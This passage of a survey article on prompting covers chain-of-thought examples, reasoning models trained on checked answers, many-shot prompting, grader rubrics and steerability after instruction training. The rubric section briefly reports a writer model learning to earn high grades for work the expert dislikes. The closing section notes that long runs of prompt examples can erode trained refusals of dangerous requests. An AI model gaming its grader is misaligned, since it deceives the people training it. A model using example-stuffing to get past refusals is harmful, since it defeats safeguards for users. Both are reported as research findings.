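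The definition addresses the objection from critics such as Raghavendra and colleagues by making the target score explicit. A few hundred bytes may be enough to reach 70% but far too few to reach 95%. However, the definition doesn't specify what counts as short, so people can accept all the measurements and still disagree about the word "superficial". It also doesn't count the work of finding the program, so a 500-byte prompt counts as 500 bytes even if someone used thousands of labelled problems to choose it.

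### Cost per answer

Program length also doesn't measure how much computation a method needs each time it is used. URIAL adds 1,011 tokens to every request, though caching removes most of the repeated work. Han's method adds up to 3,000 tokens that change with each request, so caching doesn't help. Pass@20 requires 20 answers and some way of choosing among them.

Training takes more computation than prompting at the start but adds none per request. LIMA was trained on about 750,000 tokens of data in 15 passes, for a total of about 11 million tokens. Training on a token takes roughly three times as much computation as reading it, so on a model of the same size, LIMA's training took about as much computation as reading URIAL's prompt 33,000 times without caching. A service with a million requests a day would reach that number in under an hour. Writing and selecting LIMA's answers was a larger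 expense, and Zhou and colleagues considered that work hard to scale up.

Prompting still takes fewer resources than fine-tuning for small or changing jobs. Han points out that it also lets developers test a model partway through pretraining without fine-tuning every saved version.

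## Examples in prompts for instruction-trained and reasoning models, 2022 to 2026

Between 2022 and 2025, methods for getting language models to reason went through the same stages as methods for getting them to follow instructions. Researchers first put worked examples in the prompt, and soon found that one general sentence had much of the same effect. Developers then trained models to reason by default. Examples have become less important at each stage. They still help with some tasks, but instruction training may have made models worse at using them for others.

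### From worked examples to one sentence

The examples in GPT-3's prompts went straight from a question to its answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) wrote out the steps in between in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. The plain version gives only the answer, 11, while the worked version first explains that the cans hold 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. The next question is about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 after the plain example, but after the worked one it subtracted 20 from 23, added 6 and got the correct answer, 9.

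"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" (2022) used the same eight handwritten worked examples for nearly all its maths tests. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, they raised the accuracy of the largest PaLM model from 17.9% to 56.9%. A GPT-3 model fine-tuned on the task, with a second model to check its answers, had reached 55%.

Wei and colleagues tested several explanations for why including reasoning steps in the examples helped. To test whether the extra tokens just gave the model more computation, they had it write a row of dots before answering. To test whether the steps helped it recall relevant knowledge, they put the steps after the answer. Neither version did better than plain examples. Having the model write only an equation helped little on GSM8K, though it worked on problems with one or two steps. Correct answers usually came with sound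 reasoning. Of 50 correct answers from LaMDA, a smaller model, only two were reached by luck.

Worked examples helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent steps that made no sense, and often did worse with worked examples than with plain ones.

The choice of examples mattered less than it had for film reviews. Three people wrote solutions in their own styles, and the team also drew sets at random from GSM8K's training data. All of these worked solutions beat plain examples by a wide margin. If almost any worked solution will do, the examples may mainly get the model to write out steps, and asking it to do so might be enough.

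In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) started the model's answer with "Let's think step by step", then called the model again to extract the final answer from its response. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's instruction-trained models.

| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 17.7 | 10.4 |
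| Eight plain examples | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| Eight worked examples | 93.0 | 48.7 |
| Eight worked examples and the sentence | 92.8 | 51.5 |

On GSM8K, the sentence "Let's think step by step" produced about four-fifths of the improvement that eight worked examples did. The effect didn't depend on instruction training, since the sentence also raised the pretrained PaLM's score from 12.5% to 43.0%. The same sentence can be used with any kind of problem, whereas worked examples helped less when they showed a different type of question from the one in the test. But it didn't improve accuracy on commonsense questions, and on one such test accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%.

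### Reasoning learned from checked answers

The Chinese company DeepSeek then trained a model to reason without showing it any worked solutions. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the team started from a pretrained model and gave it problems whose answers a program could check, such as maths with a single numerical result. A fixed prompt told the model to reason first and then answer. The model wrote 16 responses to each problem, and each received a reward r for a correct answer in the right format. Training then made a response more or less probable according to its advantage:

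Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose responses are scored only on correctness, and 4 of the 16 are right and score 1 while the rest score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, there is no difference in scores to learn from, so the method needs problems that the model solves only some of the time.

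During training, the model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses became much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. The team had avoided training it on human solutions because these often leave out such checking. The responses of this first version, R1-Zero, were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so the team trained the released model, R1, partly on thousands of example conversations.

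DeepSeek's paper on R1 lists as a limitation that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades" the model's performance. DeepSeek recommends describing the problem directly and specifying the output format, without examples. However, the paper's own results include a score for R1 on the reading test DROP with three examples. Few-shot prompting may hurt R1 because the prompts in the first stage of training contained a single problem and no examples, which would have made a prompt full of solved problems unfamiliar.

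### Do examples harm reasoning models?

Other experiments only partly support DeepSeek's warning. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models high-quality solutions written by R1 itself as examples, and accuracy still fell as they added more. *Absurd World* (2026) tested reasoning on problems with altered real-world rules. A later version of R1 solved every problem without examples but only 88% to 98% with them, depending on the rules. Training to reason can't be the only cause of the harm in that test, because nearly all the ordinary models also did worse with examples, some by far more. Claude 3.5 Haiku fell from 89% to 67% on one set of rules.

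Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, reached the opposite conclusion. They tested smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, along with two other open reasoning models. Worked examples or the step-by-step sentence improved accuracy in 72% of cases, and one example worked better than several. Some of their results with five examples, in percent:

| Model | AIME, no examples | AIME, examples | MATH, no examples | MATH, examples |
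|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | 36.7 | 23.3 | 64.3 | 66.7 |
| 14 billion | 6.7 | 33.0 | 35.3 | 72.1 |
| 32 billion | 10.0 | 43.3 | 42.3 | 79.0 |

The scores without examples look wrong, since it is hard to believe that the 8-billion-weight model is more than three times as good at AIME as the 32-billion-weight one. Without examples, many responses contained fewer than 30 tokens of reasoning, while the largest model averaged 414 "reflections" (phrases such as "Wait" that begin a check) per AIME problem. With examples, it averaged fewer than three. The examples seem to have fixed a setup in which the models either barely reasoned or kept rechecking their work. This is useful for people whose models have the same problem, but it doesn't show that examples help a reasoning model that is working properly.

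*Many-Shot CoT-ICL* is a more serious challenge to DeepSeek's claim because it includes the full-size R1. Both R1 and QwQ, a 32-billion-weight reasoning model, improved steadily on mathematics as the prompt contained more worked examples, while Llama 3.3, which isn't a reasoning model, got worse. Reasoning also helped Qwen3 14B use the same prompt of 128 examples, with which it scored 73.1% on geometry with its reasoning mode on and 65.8% with it off. R1's upward trend contradicts the idea that more examples always hurt it, but doesn't by itself show that R1 does better with examples than with none.

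*Symbolic or Numerical?* (2025) reports that, on physics problems, examples reduced R1's calculation errors from 6 to 4 but raised them from 2 to 10 in a 32-billion-weight model trained on R1's outputs. These counts are small and therefore weak evidence, but they fit the general pattern that the effect of examples varies by model.

The content and length of the examples probably explain some of the disagreement. KATE improved GPT-3's answers by retrieving labelled examples for each question, but in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), replacing random examples with retrieved ones lowered accuracy from 68.1% to 26.5% in some settings. The retrieved examples were problems the model sometimes got wrong, and their solutions were long. The paper attributes the drop to the prompt's length and to distraction from the problem being solved.

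Even for ordinary instruction-trained models, worked examples in mathematics now do little except show the answer format. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found that popular testing programs for GSM8K treat the last number in a response as the answer. Without examples, models often put the answer in a box and then kept writing, so the programs scored correct answers as wrong. After the team fixed this, nearly all recent models did at least as well without examples as with eight. Replacing half of the words in the examples with "XXX" made little difference to the largest recent model. Older and weaker models, such as the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, still gained from the examples even with correct scoring.

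Mathematics is a poor test of what examples can teach, because the rules are the same in every problem and the model already knows them. *The Curse of CoT* (2025) used nine tests in which the model has to infer a pattern from the examples, such as translating into an artificial language. Ordinary models scored an average of 5.1 points higher when they answered immediately than when they wrote out their reasoning, and the gap grew with more examples.

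### The value of a description, measured in examples

Wang and colleagues got better results by having the model first turn the worked examples into written insights, then apply those insights to the new problem. This raised GPT-4.1's score on the 2025 AIME by 14 points. The examples evidently contained useful information that the model could use better as a written description.

How many examples is a description worth? Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, worked this out for an artificial task in which the right answer is known exactly. The task is to predict a number y from d input numbers. A hidden rule multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, and random noise is then added. An example is a set of inputs with its y. A description states each hidden weight to within about τ, and its specificity is c = 1/τ². For an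 ideal predictor, the expected errors are

with the description alone: d / c

with t examples alone: d / (t − d − 1)

The second formula assumes that the predictor has almost no prior information about the weights. The errors are equal when t = c + d + 1. With five inputs and a description accurate to within about 0.1, c is 100 and the description gives the same error as about 106 examples.

That value depends on how reliable the description is. If there is a 10% chance that it belongs to a different task, it is worth fewer than five examples, however precise it is, because an ideal predictor has to allow for that chance. Examples show whether the description fits the task, so once the prompt also contains 100 of them, the same description is worth another 83 examples.

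A description of only three of the five weights is worth about 3 examples by itself and 44 when added to 100 examples. Describing the part of a task that is easy to state and giving examples of the rest can therefore work much better than doing either alone.

Nguyen and colleagues then gave language models the description along with a statement of how precise and reliable it was. Every model made far too little use of a highly specific description without reasoning, but most came close to the ideal predictor with it. This may be one reason that reasoning models need fewer examples. The exact number of examples a description can replace applies only to this artificial task, because nobody can measure how specific an ordinary instruction such as "write in a friendly tone" is.

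### Current advice from developers

Most prompts now describe the task instead of demonstrating it. Nguyen and colleagues note that they consist largely of standing instructions from a developer, the user's requests, earlier turns of the conversation, and files that explain a procedure to an AI agent. Examples are laborious to write for jobs that take an agent many hours.

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, includes examples among its techniques, but its first general principle is to give clear and explicit instructions. It compares the model to a brilliant new employee who doesn't know how the organisation works. It advises users to specify the output format and any constraints, and to number the steps when their order matters. It also suggests testing a prompt by showing it to a colleague who knows little about the task, since a prompt that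 would confuse the colleague will also confuse Claude.

This is close to DeepSeek's advice to state the problem and the format, and it resembles the instructions that GPT-2 failed to follow in the Turking Test. Anthropic publishes a separate guide for each recent model and advises users to test any technique that it measured on a different one. A prompt that works on one model still may not work on the next.

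### Jobs that examples still do

Examples remain useful when users can't easily describe what they want in the prompt. The boundaries between an organisation's own categories, for instance, often follow past decisions that nobody has written down. *Seeing the Unseen* (Wu, Guo and Mi, 2026) tested this on posts and search results that advertise illegal goods and services. With examples in the prompt, open models with around 7 billion weights did about as well as models fine-tuned on 22 times as many labelled examples.

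When the models separated illegal advertising from ordinary text, most of the improvement came from the first 16 to 32 examples. Sorting the posts into 13 categories was harder, and accuracy was still rising at 128 examples. For more than half of the 12 illegal categories, leaving the category out of the examples lowered performance by less than 6%. Without meaningful label words, the share of harmless posts that the model flagged rose from 8% to 42%, so a company that uses internal codes as labels should probably put a plain-language name beside each one.

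Examples also help convey tone. A user who wants an email in their own style can paste in several old emails far more easily than they can describe how they write.

A few examples still have their largest measured effects on output format. In *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting*, Upasani, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.3, an instruction-trained model with 70 billion weights, on a range of tasks. Translation scores are BLEU, and the other figures are percentages of exact matches.

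| Task | Baseline | 4 examples | 32 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting facts from documents (FDA) | 39.7 | 86.8 | 89.7 |
| Extracting facts from web pages (SWDE) | 74.2 | 92.9 | 96.4 |
| School science questions (ARC, hard set) | 38.8 | 93.7 | 93.5 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 87.6 | 94.7 | 94.8 |
| Graduate science questions (GPQA) | 48.0 | 51.9 | 48.8 |
| English to German | 34.5 | 37.0 | 37.5 |

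The model must have already known most of the ARC answers but given them in a form that the scoring program rejected, because four solved questions can't have taught it enough science to go from 39% to 94%. Examples barely helped on GPQA, where the difficulty lies in the science. A precise instruction about the format might have produced much of the same gain, but the experiment didn't include one.

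### Prompts with hundreds or thousands of examples

GPT-3's context window limited most prompts to 100 examples or fewer. By 2024, some models could take in thousands. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal et al., 2024) reported that accuracy often kept improving as the number of examples grew, particularly on tasks with a fixed structure.

Upasani and colleagues tested when adding examples stops improving accuracy. They used the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and Banking77, a dataset of bank customers' messages with 77 possible labels. Accuracy rose until the prompt contained about 50 to 70 examples per label. At 70 per label, the prompt contains 5,390 examples, which fill the model's context window of 128,000 tokens. The order of the examples still changed accuracy by 2 to 3 points.

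The model scored 82.3% with 5,390 random examples and 83.4% with just 77, one per label, each chosen for its similarity to the new message. Caching saves less with the shorter prompt because the examples change with every message, but the prompt is only about a seventieth as long. Adding more examples by the same method lowered accuracy, which fell to 67.4% at 70 per label. The team suggests that the extra examples were redundant and crowded out variety.

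They also compared this model with its pretrained version on the same random examples:

| Examples per label | Pretrained Llama 3.1 8B | Instruction-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 33.9% | 80.8% |
| 70 | 35.9% | 82.3% |

With one to five examples per label, the pretrained model did little better than guessing. In this test, instruction training greatly improved the model's use of examples. The comparison covers only one dataset and one pair of models. Both models received the same prompt, which may have suited the instruction-trained model better, as FLAN's instructions did.

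### Rubrics and graded examples

Training often uses one language model to grade another's work, and the grader's prompt can also contain either examples or descriptions. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to write short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 standing in for a human expert whose time is scarce. A second copy of Qwen graded most of the stories. The researchers tried to bring its grades closer to the expert's by giving it either a written rubric or five stories with the expert's full assessments.

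The writer can learn to earn high grades for work that the expert dislikes, as can also happen with InstructGPT's reward model. This happened sooner with graded examples than with rubrics, even when both produced grades that initially matched the expert's well. Rubrics achieved up to 35% of the improvement from training directly on the expert's grades, while using about one-fiftieth as many of those grades. With neither in the prompt, training achieved 8% of that improvement.

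This may be because five examples leave out much of what makes a story good, and the writer can exploit whatever is missing. But the result depended on using one prompt for every story. When the researchers wrote a separate prompt for each story topic, two graded examples per topic achieved around 35% and rubrics achieved almost nothing. In a second experiment, on planning research with Claude Haiku 4.5, rubrics did no better than the original grading prompt. Fine-tuning the grader on the expert's assessments worked best in both experiments, and with Haiku it matched the expert's own grades while using a tenth as many.

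### Weaker steering by examples

Tasks like labelling bank messages and extracting facts have one right answer, and the examples help the model find it. In other tasks, such as predicting how one particular person will vote, the examples may have to move the model away from what it would normally write. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, call a model's ability to adjust to examples in this way in-context steerability. They suspected that instruction training weakens this ability, as it had weakened Flan-PaLM's response to flipped labels.

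They assembled more than 90 tasks, such as predicting a person's survey answers from their earlier ones, or continuing a series of random numbers drawn from an unknown distribution. They then compared pretrained and instruction-trained versions of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. The main measure was the loss on each output, given the task description z and the earlier outputs:

loss = −log p(yₖ | z, y₀, …, yₖ₋₁)

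A model's loss is low when it gives the real output a high probability. On tasks with free-text outputs, the instruction-trained version had a higher loss in 117 of 144 comparisons, about the same loss in 25 and a lower loss in 2. Where accuracy could be measured, it fell significantly in 35 of 76 comparisons and rose in 7. The researchers tried three prompt layouts with the instruction-trained models and counted only the best result, so an unsuitable layout is unlikely to explain the worse results. On eight ordinary tests of ability, by contrast, instruction training raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2, which fits the Banking77 result.

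The rise in loss makes the damage look somewhat worse than it is. When Gemma predicted individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, its accuracy fell only from 42.1% to 40.4%, but its loss rose from 1.50 to 4.10. This means the probability it typically gave the real answer fell from about 22% to less than 2%. It chose the right answer almost as often as before but had become far too sure of its choices. That matters little to someone who wants a single best guess, but a great deal to someone who wants to simulate the range of opinion in a population or generate varied test data.

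The proposed fix, also called Spectrum Tuning, trains a pretrained model on long sequences from many such tasks. Each sequence contains a description followed by a series of outputs in random order, and the model learns to predict only the outputs. It must predict the first output from the description alone, so it does best by spreading its probability over everything that fits. For later outputs, it has to learn from the earlier ones. A fifth of the sequences have no description.

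On new tasks, the resulting models had a lower loss than the pretrained ones in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons, but with free text they usually only matched them. The training therefore preserves an ability that the model already had from pretraining. Because it starts from the pretrained weights and includes no chat data, it doesn't restore that ability to an existing chatbot. A developer who wants both the ability and a good assistant still has to find a way to combine them.

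### Weaker steering by instructions

The three companies that made those models each combined many kinds of training, so the comparison can't show which kind caused the damage. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) ran a controlled experiment on a different kind of steering, using prompts with an explicit instruction about which view to take and no examples.

They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, one for each side of a cultural difference such as individualism and collectivism. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to prefer one side, and tested them on new questions throughout training. A question counted as steerable only if the model gave the individualist answer when told to take an individualist view and the collectivist answer when told to take a collectivist view.

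At the start of training, the models could take either side when instructed. They soon chose the trained side by default on nearly every question, as intended, but with more training they increasingly chose it even when told to take the opposite view. This happened with supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and a related method that learns directly from preferences, and it spread to topics absent from the training. The models kept the ability to take the other side longer when they answered in their own words. Some could still argue for that side after they had stopped choosing its answer from a list.

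A model might fail in this way because it refuses to take the other view or because it can no longer identify which answer expresses that view. Dierking and colleagues therefore also asked the models which answer matched each view. The models' accuracy on this question declined at almost the same rate, and refusals explained only a small share of the failures.

That suggested brief training might repair the loss. The researchers took the Llama models that had become almost impossible to steer and briefly trained them to identify which answer matches which view. Both identification and steering rose from near zero to over 90%, while the models mostly kept their default. Some of the gain may be simple transfer from one task to the other, because their prompts are worded alike. The experiment also used a much more one-sided training signal than commercial developers do, so it shows that such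 training can cause the loss, but not how much of the loss exists in the models people use.

A second repair changes the training objective so that the default doesn't become one-sided. The developer sets a target q for how often each view s should appear, and training pays a penalty for straying from it. In theory, the best compromise is

p(s) ∝ p_RLHF(s)^(1−α) × q(s)^α

where p_RLHF is how often ordinary RLHF would produce the view and α, between 0 and 1, grows with the weight on the target. Suppose that RLHF would produce one view 98% of the time, the target is an even split and α is 0.5. The two terms are √(0.98 × 0.5) = 0.7 and √(0.02 × 0.5) = 0.1, so the less favoured view appears 12.5% of the time instead of 2%. In preliminary tests on an 8-billion-weight Llama model, the method moved the mix of views towards its target while the model learned a different preference. The researchers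 have not yet tested whether it keeps models steerable.

Developers want some trained behaviour to be harder to change through the prompt. Long runs of examples can weaken what a model learned in training, including its refusals of dangerous requests. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this during pretraining by giving the model a separate input for signals about what the coming text should be like. An ordinary pretrained model has to infer this from the text so far, as in the Bayesian theory of few-shot prompting, so whoever writes the text can change what it infers. In the paper's 3-billion-weight model, the text can't alter the separate input. The model was easier to steer than comparable open models and kept following the separate input when the prompt conflicted with it. This design would presumably make examples in the prompt less effective whenever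 they conflict with the separate signal, which suits a developer enforcing a rule better than a user who wants the model to pick up a style.
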